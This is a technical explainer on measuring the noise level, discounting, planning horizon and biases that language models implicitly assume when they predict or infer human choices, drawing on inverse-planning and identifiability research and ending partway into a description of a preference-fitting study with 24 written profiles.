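# Testing What Language Models Assume About Human Rationality, Using Simulated Agents

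## How a language model stands in for a model of human choice

A model of human choice is a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take, given the person's goal, beliefs and situation. Psychologists use such rules to explain behaviour, and roboticists use them to predict what a nearby person will do. Researchers long wrote these rules by hand, but some now take the probabilities from a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. For example, the passage can describe a hungry person standing between two restaurants. The probability the program gives to a continuation in which the person enters one of them can then serve as the probability that the person chooses that restaurant.

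The same probabilities, which give how likely each action is under each possible goal, can also be used to infer a person's goal from their action. How firm that inference should be depends on how reliably people act on their goals. The author of a hand-written rule has to choose a number for that reliability, whereas a language model's probabilities imply one without anyone choosing it. They also imply assumptions about how far ahead people plan and which mistakes they tend to make.

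### The parts of a choice model

Reward is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person. Since people rarely know what an action will lead to, a choice model also needs their belief, a probability for each way the world might be. Someone who is 95% sure that a restaurant is open will walk there even on a day it is closed. Reward and belief together determine the value of each action, Q(a), which is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and carrying on from there.

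Two more quantities determine how much "carrying on from there" counts. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead the person considers. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose one path gives a reward of 8 at once and another gives 10 after three steps. With δ at 0.95, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.95³, about 8.6, and the person waits for it. With δ at 0.9, it is worth about 7.3, and the person takes the 8. Someone with a horizon of two steps takes the 8 whatever the discount factor, because they don't consider the 10.

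People do not always take the action with the highest value, even by their own lights. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

The probability of each action is exp(β · Q), where Q is the action's value, divided by the sum of exp(β · Q) over all available actions. The parameter β is called the noise level, even though a higher β means less noise. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. If two options differ in value by 2 points, the better one has a probability of 73% when β is 0.5 and 98% when β is 2. Because β is a rate per point of reward, its value means little without the units of reward.

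Random error of this kind scatters choices around the best option. A bias shifts choices away from maximising expected reward in the same direction each time. People who overrate small probabilities, for example, will keep paying too much for long shots, and averaging over many of their choices does not remove the error. A choice model can include a bias as an extra parameter, such as one that distorts the stated probabilities before Q is calculated.

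### Running the model backwards

The likelihood of a goal is the probability that the observed actions would have if the person held that goal. A likelihood model is any model that supplies such probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used this rule to model how people infer the intentions of others. Sixteen volunteers watched a small circle move through a maze with three marked goals, and rated at various points how likely each goal was. In the model, the circle incurs a small penalty for every step until it arrives, so the best plan is the shortest path, and β sets how reliably the circle follows that plan. The model reproduced some fairly subtle judgments.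 If the wall had a gap in it and the circle walked around the wall anyway, volunteers rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, since a circle heading there would have taken the short cut. When the wall was solid, they did not treat the same detour as evidence against that goal.

Baker and colleagues estimated the noise level that their volunteers assumed by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose goal probabilities best matched the ratings. The study is an early example of recovering an observer's hidden rationality assumption from the observer's answers. In the best model, which lets the circle change its goal along the way, the fitted β was 2.0. In a second experiment, where volunteers saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been earlier, it was 0.5. If a straight step costs one unit, a move that wastes one unit is about 7 times less likely than the best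 move when β is 2.0, but only 1.6 times less likely when β is 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower value. The later task may have been harder, or the new instructions, which told volunteers that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", may have led them to expect more erratic circles.

The fitted value of β also depended on the model's other assumptions. A simpler version, in which the circle has one fixed goal, fitted the first experiment best at a β of 0.5, because it could explain a change of direction only as noise. This is a reason to be careful with any single figure for β, since the fitted noise includes whatever behavior the rest of the model can't explain.

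Hand-written models of this type, with explicit assumptions, are still in use. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) modelled players of a treasure hunt who could pay to watch another player before moving. Their choice rule is the Boltzmann rule with a minus sign, because it uses a plan's cost instead of its value, and β is a parameter in the equation that anyone can change. Human players watched for slightly longer than the model did. Ying and colleagues suggest that the players may have allowed for the chance that the other player's last move was a mistake, which would amount to assuming a lower β than the model's.

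### Where the language model comes in

A hand-written model needs a full description of the situation, the rewards and the choice rule. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) identifies this as the approach's main weakness, since performance can fall when real behaviour breaks the model's assumptions. Hand-written models can also require too much computation. For a robot that learns household tasks from demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule would require solving a new planning problem for many moments of the demonstration and many candidate goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes this as intractable and instead uses a yes-or-no check of whether the demonstration achieves the candidate goal and fits a plan for it. This check assumes that the demonstrator completed the task, so the system cannot infer that a person who struggles with a jar and gives up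 wanted to open it.

A language model seems to remove both obstacles, because it needs only a description in words and returns a probability for nearly any action that words can describe. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) presents an example, a scalable Bayesian planner tested on 600 questions about videos of a person searching for things in an apartment. The planner first turns the video into a written record of scenes and actions. It then takes two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief, and uses a language model to get the probability of each action under each hypothesis. If walking to the cabinet is four times as likely for someone who wants wine as for someone who wants a pear, that step multiplies the odds on wine by four. The planner adds the logarithms of these ratios over all the steps and picks the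 hypothesis that the total favors.

The planner answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier system and 93.0% for people. The substitution therefore works reasonably well for finding which goal is more probable. Accuracy is a much weaker test of how much more probable that goal should be, because a narrow lead and a huge one get the same score.

No one sets a noise level in this procedure. The paper's β controls a stage of training and is unrelated to how reliably people choose. A discount factor appears in the formal definition of the person's decision problem but not in the equations for inferring the goal, which use the language model's probabilities in place of planning.

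Engineering choices can change the implied noise level without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that their largest model did better when guided by a small model that had been trained further on 1,000 computer-generated videos of household behaviour. They multiply the large model's probability for an action by the ratio of the small model's probability after this training to its probability before. If all three models followed the Boltzmann rule and agreed on the value of every action, their exponents would combine to give a noise level of β(large) + β(trained) − β(untrained). Training that raised the small model's β from 0.5 to 1.5 would then raise the combined β by 1, so the system would treat people as more reliable. Any such shift would come from the regularity of the generated videos, not from evidence about real people.

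Other systems get their likelihoods differently. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, prompt a language model for the likelihood of each action under each hypothesis, rescale the answers to add up to 1, and then apply Bayes' rule. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would plausibly do under each goal. Another query then compares those predictions with what the person did, and the degree of match serves as the likelihood. There is no reason to expect these methods to imply the same β, even if they use the same language model.

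Gelpí and colleagues compared their system with an ideal observer that explicitly assumes the agent believes each restaurant has a 95% chance of being open, heads efficiently for its favourite, and makes a random move 1% of the time. The system's conclusions correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.94 when GPT-4o supplied the likelihoods. This is strong agreement about which preferences the evidence favours, but a correlation can stay high when one set of probabilities is consistently more confident than the other. It therefore does not establish that GPT-4o's likelihoods assume a rate of random moves close to 1%.

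### The noise level that nobody set

A small invented case shows how to read the missing number off the probabilities. A person chooses between two options, worth 10 and 8 to them, and a language model gives an 88% probability that they take the better one. For two options the Boltzmann rule rearranges into a formula for β:

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (difference in value)

With p at 0.88, the numerator is ln(7.33), or about 2.0, and the difference in value is 2, so β is about 1.0. Suppose that real people take the better option 62% of the time. The same formula then gives ln(1.63) / 2, or about 0.25. In that case, the language model's answer implies choices about four times as sensitive to reward as real people's.

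The gap matters most when an observer uses the model to infer a person's goal from their choices. Suppose the first option is equally likely to be worth 10 to the person and the second 8, or the reverse, and the person picks the first option three times. If the observer relies on the language model, each pick multiplies the odds that the person values the first option more by 7.33, and three picks bring those odds to about 394 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. If the observer uses the true rate, each pick multiplies the odds by 1.63, and the probability after three picks is 81%. Passing 99% would then take ten picks in a row.

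The observer who uses the true rate also has the right level of confidence. Among people who choose the option that fits their goal 62% of the time and happen to pick the same option three times, 19 in 100 have the opposite goal to the one their choices suggest. The other observer puts that chance at about 1 in 400. Both observers name the same goal as more likely, so a test that scored only the final answer would rate them equal. Correcting the noise level that the second observer assumes would close the gap, provided someone has measured the true level.

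### What an audit would report

A language model's implicit rationality assumption is the noise level, planning horizon and biases that would reproduce the probabilities it gives to people's actions. An audit would try to measure all of these, beginning with forward queries, which state the goal and ask which action the person will take, as in the case of the 10 and the 8. Counterfactual queries repeat a question with one fact changed. If β is 1.0, raising the worse option from 8 to 9 should lower the probability of the better choice from 88% to 73%. Delaying the better reward further tests the horizon and the discount factor. Turning gains into losses tests for bias. If the probability of the better choice drops to 55% when the person must lose either 8 or 10, the same two-point difference implies a β of 0.1, and no single noise level fits both answers.

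Inverse queries show the actions and ask what the person wants or believes. A language model's answers to them may be inconsistent with its answers to forward queries. If its predictions imply a β of 1.0, then after seeing three picks that match a goal, it should give that goal a probability of 99.7%. An answer of 81% would mean that it uses one assumption for prediction and another for inference. The experimenter can check which answers are right by using simulated agents, which are programs that act from a reward, beliefs, noise level, horizon and biases that the experimenter has chosen. The fitting method needs a separate check, called parameter recovery, in which the experimenter generates choices with a known β and tests whether the method returns that value.

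The result would be a short list with a range for each entry, and the ranges can be wide. If the experimenter asks the 10-versus-8 question 50 times and the model picks the better option 44 times, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 76% to 94%, which corresponds to a β between 0.6 and 1.4. More questions would narrow that range, but more data doesn't reduce every kind of uncertainty. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) considers both the usual β and a limit on how much computation an agent can do. On a task that involved working out which object a speaker meant, every version of the model predicted well, but the fitted values of the two parameters implied different things about the speakers.

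The list may also need more than one noise level. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, fits a four-parameter model, with separate β values for gains and losses, to people's choices and to language models' own choices. GPT-4.1's β was high for gains but near zero for losses, meaning that it chose almost at random between losses, as people did. A language model's own choices may differ from those it predicts for people, so an audit would have to distinguish the two.

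A fitted parameter may also not measure what its name suggests. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fits models of how players reason about one another. The parameters tracked human behaviour in all three predicted ways, but the link was weaker and only partial among the language models. Copies of one model under one prompt behaved so alike that there was little variation for the parameters to explain, and the study treats the parameters as interpretable only for the human participants.

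No published study appears to run the whole procedure on one language model, from forward queries to simulated agents to a list of parameters with ranges, though researchers have carried out the steps separately. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It poses both forward and inverse queries and fits 18 existing models of choice to one language model's predictions, but its evidence comes from human decisions, so the true reward and noise level behind each choice are unknown. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), by contrast, a language model watches players with preset strategies, such as copying the last move, and forecasts what they will do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes related work that recovers a language model's prior instead. In one such study, researchers used GPT-4's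 predictions about how long things last to infer which durations it implicitly treats as typical.

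## Which hidden assumptions can be recovered, and which cannot

An audit can infer assumptions from probabilities only if different assumptions would produce different probabilities, and often they don't. A choice depends on reward, beliefs, noise, horizon and biases, and a change in one can exactly cancel a change in another, so that no amount of data would reveal either change. Theorists in economics, psychology and machine learning have identified many of these ambiguities, and some of them disappear when the experimenter controls the question.

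### Wants and planning

Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Most people would say that she wants money and overestimates her chance of winning, but other explanations fit her behaviour just as well. She might want to buy tickets for their own sake and be perfectly good at getting what she wants. She might want above all to avoid buying tickets, but plan so badly that she always does the opposite. Or she might want nothing at all and buy tickets from a habit that no goal could change. Watching her for another year won't show which explanation is right, because they all predict that she will keep buying a ticket every Friday.

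Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns a reward into a rule for acting. An observer sees only the resulting actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, so observation by itself rules out no reward. Their proof uses three extreme pairs, which match the odd readings of the lottery ticket:

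- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a perfectly bad planner, which always picks the lowest-scoring action, with the same reward multiplied by −1
- an indifferent planner, which acts the same way under every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere

Preferring the simplest explanation probably doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three extreme pairs consist of that description plus a few short operations, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to record the size of every bias. For instance,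 irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about length assumes a programming language in which operations such as taking a maximum are short. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, which they support with examples but do not prove. But the sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which both the planner and the reward are reversed, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. A machine that adopted the mirror image would work against everything the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share "normative assumptions" (beliefs about what people are likely to want and how well they pursue it) that they did not learn from observation.

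Under the Boltzmann rule, a person with a β of 1 who values two options at 10 and 8 is as likely to choose each option as a person with a β of −1 who values them at −10 and −8. Modellers exclude the second person by requiring β to be at least zero, but people's choices don't support that requirement.

### What stating the reward achieves

An auditor can choose the goals of the person a language model is asked about, while someone watching a stranger cannot choose the stranger's goals. This lets the auditor test the language model's planner, meaning how it assumes people get from goals to actions, and separate explanations that observation alone could not. Suppose an auditor specifies in a forward query that restaurant A is worth 10 to a person and restaurant B is worth 8, and the language model gives A a probability of 88%. The auditor then swaps the values and asks again. If the language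 model assumes that people pursue their goals, B should now get 88%. If it assumes that people act from fixed habit, A should still get 88%. If it assumed that people defeat their own goals, it would have favoured B in the first query.

This solution is only partial, because the auditor controls the words of the question but not the value the language model attaches to them. If the model assumes people hardly care about points, its predictions will look noisy even if it also assumes people choose very reliably when something matters. The auditor sees only the combined result of translating words into value and value into choice, so a misreading at one step can be mistaken for an assumption at the other. The model may also assume people have wants that the question doesn't mention. If the better restaurant is across a busy road and the model assumes people dislike crossing, its predictions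 would look noisy. Swapping the restaurants' locations would reveal that assumption.

The mixture does not harm predictions of choices as long as later questions use the same wording as the audit. It matters when someone uses a β fitted to points to predict choices about pounds or minutes of waiting.

Even a correctly measured β has more than one meaning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both use the softmax formula, but the economists derive it by assuming that each person picks the best option, and that choices look random only because they depend partly on things the researcher can't see. So when a language model gives the worse restaurant a 12% chance of being chosen, it may be assuming that people mistakenly choose it 12%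 of the time, or that 12% of people have a good reason to go there, such as a friend in the kitchen. Both assumptions give the same β. A follow-up question could tell them apart by stating that the restaurants differ in nothing else the person cares about. The 12% should then fall towards zero if it came from hidden reasons, and stay the same if it came from mistakes.

### Noise and the scale of reward

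In the Boltzmann rule, β always multiplies a difference in value. If β is 1 and the options have values of 10 and 8, the product is 2. If β is 2 and the values are 5 and 4, the product is also 2, so the agent chooses the better option 88% of the time in both cases. Choices are therefore enough to recover the product, but not β or the difference in value separately.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' moves alone can't determine both the size of the reward and the temperature, which is 1/β. Multiplying both by the same positive number explains the moves equally well, so a careful player with little at stake looks the same as a careless player with a lot at stake. The paper fixes the overall size of the reward in advance, which makes it possible to separate reward from temperature, provided that the players don't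 choose completely at random and the game offers enough different comparisons.

If the researcher fixes the overall size of the rewards at twice its true value, the estimated temperature doubles and β comes out at half its true value, but the relative sizes of the rewards can still be recovered. In a simulation, Virk and colleagues varied the assumed size from a tenth of the true size to ten times it, and the error in the relative sizes stayed low. An auditor can therefore put more trust in a finding that a language model assumes people care twice as much about food as about distance than in any single figure for how reliably it assumes they choose.

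Psychologists have the same problem with human volunteers. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) point out in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* that β has a definite value in models of learning from feedback only because researchers assume that 100 points are worth 100 to everyone. Someone who cares more about points will therefore seem to choose more reliably. Similarly, if an audit finds a β of 1 for one language model and 2 for another, the second may assume that people choose more reliably, or that they care more about points.

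The choice of which quantity to fix can change a study's conclusion. Van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 participants who had to detect a signal in noise, and who differed mainly in how strong a signal they needed before reporting one. Fixing the noise at 1 in the analysis correctly showed that the differences came from this threshold, but fixing the strength of the signal at 1 made them seem to lie mostly in the noise.

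The shape of the value function can be inferred from choices, but its scale cannot. Suppose people value points by their square root, so that each extra point counts for less. A β of about 6 then gives an 88% chance of choosing 10 points over 8, but only a 65% chance of choosing 100 over 98. If value is instead proportional to points, a β that gives 88% for the first choice also gives 88% for the second. Repeating the same gap at a higher level therefore tests for diminishing returns, whatever the scale.

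### Noise and impatience

Impatience can also pass for noise. Suppose a person chooses between 3 points now and 10 points after d steps. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of waiting, which is the logarithm of the probability of waiting divided by the probability of not waiting, is

log-odds = β · (10 · δ^d − 3)

With a β of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 4 steps, the log-odds are 3.56, so the person waits 97% of the time. A person with no discounting and a β of 0.51 has the same log-odds, and so does a person with a discount factor of 0.95 and a β of 0.69. There are infinitely many other combinations in between. Asking about the four-step delay a thousand times would measure the 97% precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether people are patient and erratic or impatient and reliable.

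Testing a second delay distinguishes the two people. At 10 steps, the log-odds of waiting fall to 0.49 for the person with a discount factor of 0.9, who then waits 62% of the time, but stay at 3.56 for the person who doesn't discount. Changing the stakes at the same delay would also help, though less. If the immediate reward rises from 3 to 5 and the delay stays at 4 steps, the person who discounts waits 83% of the time and the other waits 93%.

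Choices at two delays still don't determine the form of the discounting. So far it has been exponential, with the same factor at every step. Many psychologists think that people discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. Value then falls steeply at first and more slowly later. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.198 and β = 1.38 matches the exponential discounter at both 4 and 10 steps. The table gives the probability that each of four simulated people waits for the 10 points.

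| Simulated person | 3 now, or 10 after 4 steps | 3 now, or 10 after 10 steps | 3 after 10 steps, or 10 after 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β 1, discount factor 0.9 | 97% | 62% | 42% |
| β 0.51, no discounting | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| β 0.51, no discounting, horizon of 6 steps | 97% | 18% | 50% |
| β 1.38, hyperbolic discounting with k 0.198 | 97% | 62% | 72% |

The last column comes from offering 3 points now or 10 after 15 steps, then delaying both rewards by another 10 steps. For an exponential discounter, the added delay multiplies both values by the same number, so it can weaken a preference but never reverse it. The exponential discounter in the table waits 28% of the time before the change and 42% after it, while the hyperbolic discounter goes from 34% to 72%. About 20 answers are enough to tell 42% from 72% with reasonable confidence. Asking only about a longer delay, such as 3 now or 10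 after 20 steps, would mean telling 14% from 20%, which takes about 300 answers.

### Foreseeing one's own impatience

A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can change as a reward comes closer, and people may or may not anticipate the change. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows has a reward of 30. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Before buying the membership, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. After buying it, they value the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

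Such a person's behavior depends on how they deal with the conflict. Skalse and Abate define three types. A resolute person keeps to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A naive person buys it but then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise, so they go home without buying it. All three have the same reward and discounting, so an audit that recovered only these would still predict the wrong behavior for two of the types.

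In this example, the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter also behaves exactly like an exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.5. Once a member, the exponential discounter values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, and so would not exercise either. Both value buying the membership at −1 and going home at 0, and their choice probabilities are the same at every point, whatever the noise level. Offering a contract that commits the buyer to exercising would distinguish them. The hyperbolic discounter values the contract at 1 and, with a β of 1, signs it 73% of the time. The exponential discounter values it at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 and signs it 18% of the time.

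Discounting causes a different problem for inverse queries, where the reward is the unknown. Even if the observer knows how the person discounts and what each action leads to, choices don't fully determine the reward. Suppose someone can stay on the sofa, which is worth 10 at once, or walk into the kitchen and then eat, which is also worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the kitchen is worth 9. Now suppose the walk itself is worth −3.6 and anything the person does in the kitchen is worth an extra 4. Walking to the kitchen is worth −3.6 + 0.9 × 14, which is again 9, so every choice has the same probability as before. This adjustment adds a bonus to everything done in a place and subtracts the discounted bonus from actions that lead there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem, which goes back to work in economics from 2002. With discounting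 and consequences fixed, two rewards produce the same choices exactly when they differ by an adjustment of this kind, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

For an exponential discounter this ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the adjustment does not change which plan is best. Skalse and Abate prove that this depends on exponential discounting. Take a person who, like the gym-goer, halves the value of anything one step away. Adding a cost of 2 to the walk and a bonus of 4 to the kitchen leaves all of this person's choices unchanged, since −2 + 14/2 equals 10/2. But the change matters to an assistant that plans on the person's behalf with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the original reward the sofa is the better plan, at 10 against 9, while under the adjusted reward the kitchen is better, at 10.6 against 10. Even infinite data on the person's behaviour cannot show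 which reward is right.

Their theorem covers nearly every environment in which a person's actions affect where they end up, as long as the observed person and the planner discount the next step differently. A weaker theorem guarantees the problem in some environments whenever the two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur. It also covers limited planning horizons, because a horizon of n steps is a discount function that gives full weight up to step n and none afterwards. The proofs assume that every episode ends, and they don't cover other departures from rationality, such as risk aversion.

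An open-ended inverse query may have many correct answers, so an auditor would be mistaken to mark a language model wrong for naming one reward instead of an equivalent one. In a fairer test, the model would choose between goals that predict different behaviour, such as eating and resting.

### People who are still learning

Everything so far assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same. Someone new to a neighbourhood may try five restaurants before settling on one, and the early visits reflect curiosity more than taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from watching such a person without seeing their rewards.

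What an observer can recover depends on how the person learns. One kind of learner is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who assumes that this learner's latest action is the best one will do almost as well as the learner, but can't work out how much the learner values the other options. If someone picks the same option every time, that option may be worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the options may be equally good. Both possibilities fit the choices perfectly, so every method of guessing the rewards has some learner for whom its average error never shrinks to zero.

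The second type of learner follows the Boltzmann rule, and its reward estimates gradually become accurate. It keeps choosing worse options some of the time, more often when they are nearly as good, so an observer can estimate the rewards from how often it chooses each option. The observer takes the logarithm of each option's frequency, subtracts the average of these logarithms, and divides by β. This method needs a known β and a fixed total for the rewards, so it avoids the confound between noise and scale by assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as observations accumulate. They conjecture, but do not prove, that similar guarantees hold for two less strict measures, which score how well the estimated rewards reproduce the probabilities of the learner's eventual choices, or only whether they identify a good option.

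A fitting method that doesn't model learning will treat its effects as noise. Suppose a simulated agent has a β of 2 and two options worth 10 and 8, but for the first half of its choices it doesn't know which is better and picks at random. In the second half, it picks the better one 98% of the time. Over all its choices, it picks the better one 74% of the time, which implies a β of about 0.5, a quarter of the true value. A language model that assumes people are still learning which option is better would give a similarly low figure. The auditor can check for this assumption by stating in the question how often the person has tried each option.

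### Choosing the test situations

These results suggest that an auditor choosing situations should set the reward scale first, because every estimate of β depends on it. The auditor should use one unit, state what that unit is worth to the person, and then repeat some questions in another unit to see whether β changes.

Stakes, delays and beliefs should vary independently of one another. If the larger reward always comes later, and always by the same number of steps, no number of questions will separate noise from discounting. Suppose a language model predicts a 62% chance that a person will choose a restaurant worth 10 over one worth 8. It may assume a β of about 0.25, or it may assume a β of 1 and a person who thinks there is a 15% chance that the better restaurant is closed. If the question adds that the person has just phoned and knows that both are open, the prediction should stay at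 62% in the first case and rise to 88% in the second. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes more generally how the fitted reward can absorb a person's beliefs and constraints when a model leaves out part of the situation.

The most useful situations are those where a bias and noise alone predict opposite choices. Noise can raise the probability of choosing the worse option towards 50%, but never past it. Suppose the person chooses between a sure 3 points and a 10% chance of 25, which is worth 2.5 on average. With a β of 1 and no bias, they gamble 38% of the time. Someone who treats a 10% chance as if it were 20% values the gamble at 5 and takes it 88% of the time. A figure above 50% is therefore evidence of a bias, or of some unstated value such as the fun of gambling. If the gamble were the better option,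 a high figure could come from either the bias or a high β.

A question's difficulty also affects what it can measure. Two-option questions give the most precise estimate of β when the better option has about a 92% chance of being chosen. Questions near 50% are better for finding the point at which a preference switches, such as the delay beyond which the person stops waiting. Answers close to 100% provide little information about β, because a large change in β barely changes them.

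The auditor should then run parameter recovery on the whole set of questions before giving them to a language model. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* includes such a check for a model of learning from gains and losses. The method recovered learning rates and β well, except when β was very low and choices were close to random. A poor task design can also prevent recovery, whatever the noise level. In the task in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, outcomes involved no chance, so the learning rate and the softmax temperature could not be estimated separately. The researchers fixed the learning rate at 0.06 and repeated the analysis with six values between 0.01 and 0.20 to check that their conclusions did not depend on that choice.

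## Fitting choice models to the behaviour a language model predicts

After choosing the test situations, the auditor has to turn the language model's answers into a noise level, a planning horizon and a list of biases. In the forward method, the auditor does this much as psychologists do with a volunteer's answers, by collecting many choices, writing down a choice rule with adjustable parameters, and finding the values that make those choices most probable. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give the fullest example, the Preference-Behavior Model, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They apply it to choices that a language model makes while playing a described person, but the same steps would work on predictions about someone else.

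### From answers to parameters

The auditor describes a person, a goal and a situation in words, then varies the situation many times. For Abels and colleagues, a situation is a game of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In each round, both players receive ten tokens and pick a whole number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the giver and something to the partner, so giving lowers the giver's own payoff but usually raises the total. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if they jointly contribute too little. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Choices can also help or harm the environment by an amount stated in the prompt. The prompt also states the partner's rule, such as copying the other player's last move, so the auditor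 can fit the choice model without having to guess what the language model expects of the partner.

The auditor next gets the action probabilities, either by directly reading the probability that the language model gives to each possible answer or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Abels and colleagues use the second method. They prepared 500 situations for each game, ran 100 of them ten times and ran the others once. They also mention a study by Buchanan and Foster (2026), which estimates risk preferences from the choice probabilities and relies on the economists' interpretation of them described earlier.

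Counting a language model's answers makes the estimate of β depend on temperature, a setting that has nothing to do with people. Temperature divides the logarithms of the probabilities before the language model draws an answer. If a one-word answer has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1, it comes up about 95% of the time at 0.7. An auditor who counted answers at 0.7 would report a β of 1.4 where the underlying probabilities imply 1. When the language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, temperature affects every word of that reasoning, and no simple correction exists. Abels and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6.

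Each action then needs a value. In the Preference-Behavior Model, an outcome's score depends on the player's own tokens, the partner's tokens, the gap between the two and the environment. Three weights, on money, on the gap and on the environment, have sizes that add up to 1. A fourth number, the altruism share, divides the money weight between the player and the partner. Fixing the total of the weights settles the scale of reward. Working backwards from the last round, the program computes

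Q(a) = expected change in score this round + δ × value of the best continuation

and puts these values into the choice rule

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_far(a) + ω · p_near(a)] + ε / 11

Both p_far and p_near are Boltzmann rules with the same β. The first uses Q(a), and the second uses only this round's change in score, so ω is the share of decisions on which the player considers only the current round. The lapse rate, ε, is the share of decisions on which the player picks one of the 11 numbers at random. Both Boltzmann rules add a term, b, to the exponent of the player's previous action. When b is 1, a player who is otherwise indifferent between two actions repeats the previous one 73% of the time.

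These parameters affect choices differently, even when they seem to describe the same error. One example is the first round of a two-round public goods game in which the partner will copy the player's contribution in the second round. Each token contributed returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the other player, so a selfish player loses 0.4 by giving a token now and gains 0.8 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.5, this player is indifferent and spreads contributions evenly from 0 to 10. If the player instead does not discount but ignores the second round half of the time, and β is 100, they give nothing in about half of the games and all ten tokens in the other half. Both players contribute five tokens on average, so only the spread of their choices distinguishes them.

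Changing the stakes distinguishes lapses from ordinary noise. An 88% chance of taking the better of two options that differ by 2 points fits either a β of 1 or a very high β with a lapse rate of 24%. If the difference grows to 6 points, the first explanation predicts 99.8% and the second still predicts 88%. There is also more than one way to model limited planning. In the work on latent inference budgets described earlier, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas give each agent a hidden limit on computation and infer it together with the agent's goal, whereas the Preference-Behavior Model offers only full foresight or none.

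To fit the parameters, the program multiplies together the probabilities that a candidate set of values gives to the observed choices. For example, if the language model contributed four tokens and the candidate values give that choice a probability of 0.3, the product includes a factor of 0.3. Abels and colleagues combine this product with a prior and report a range of plausible values for each parameter. Their priors favour near-perfect maximising, on the principle that a fit should include lapses or short-sightedness only when the choices are hard to explain without them.

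A rule with more parameters will usually fit its own data better, so rules have to be compared on data they were not fitted to. Abels and colleagues fit on three quarters of the situations, predict the remaining quarter and rotate until every situation has been used as a test. They keep all repeats of a situation together, because a rule fitted to nine answers to a question would easily predict the tenth. One of their six measures is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the rule assigned to the action that occurred. It is 0.69 for an action rated at 50% and 4.6 for one rated at 1%, so a rule scores much worse when it is confidently wrong.

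### Twenty-four people with stated priorities

The study's most useful feature for an auditor is that the people it describes have known priorities. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 profiles in ordinary language. One person cares only about their own payoff, another cares equally about their own payoff and the environment, and another wants the gap between the two players to be as large as possible. Each of 23 profiles has a set of target weights, and the remaining one has no target because it describes someone who cares about none of these things. Three open-weight language models played every profile in every game: Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba.

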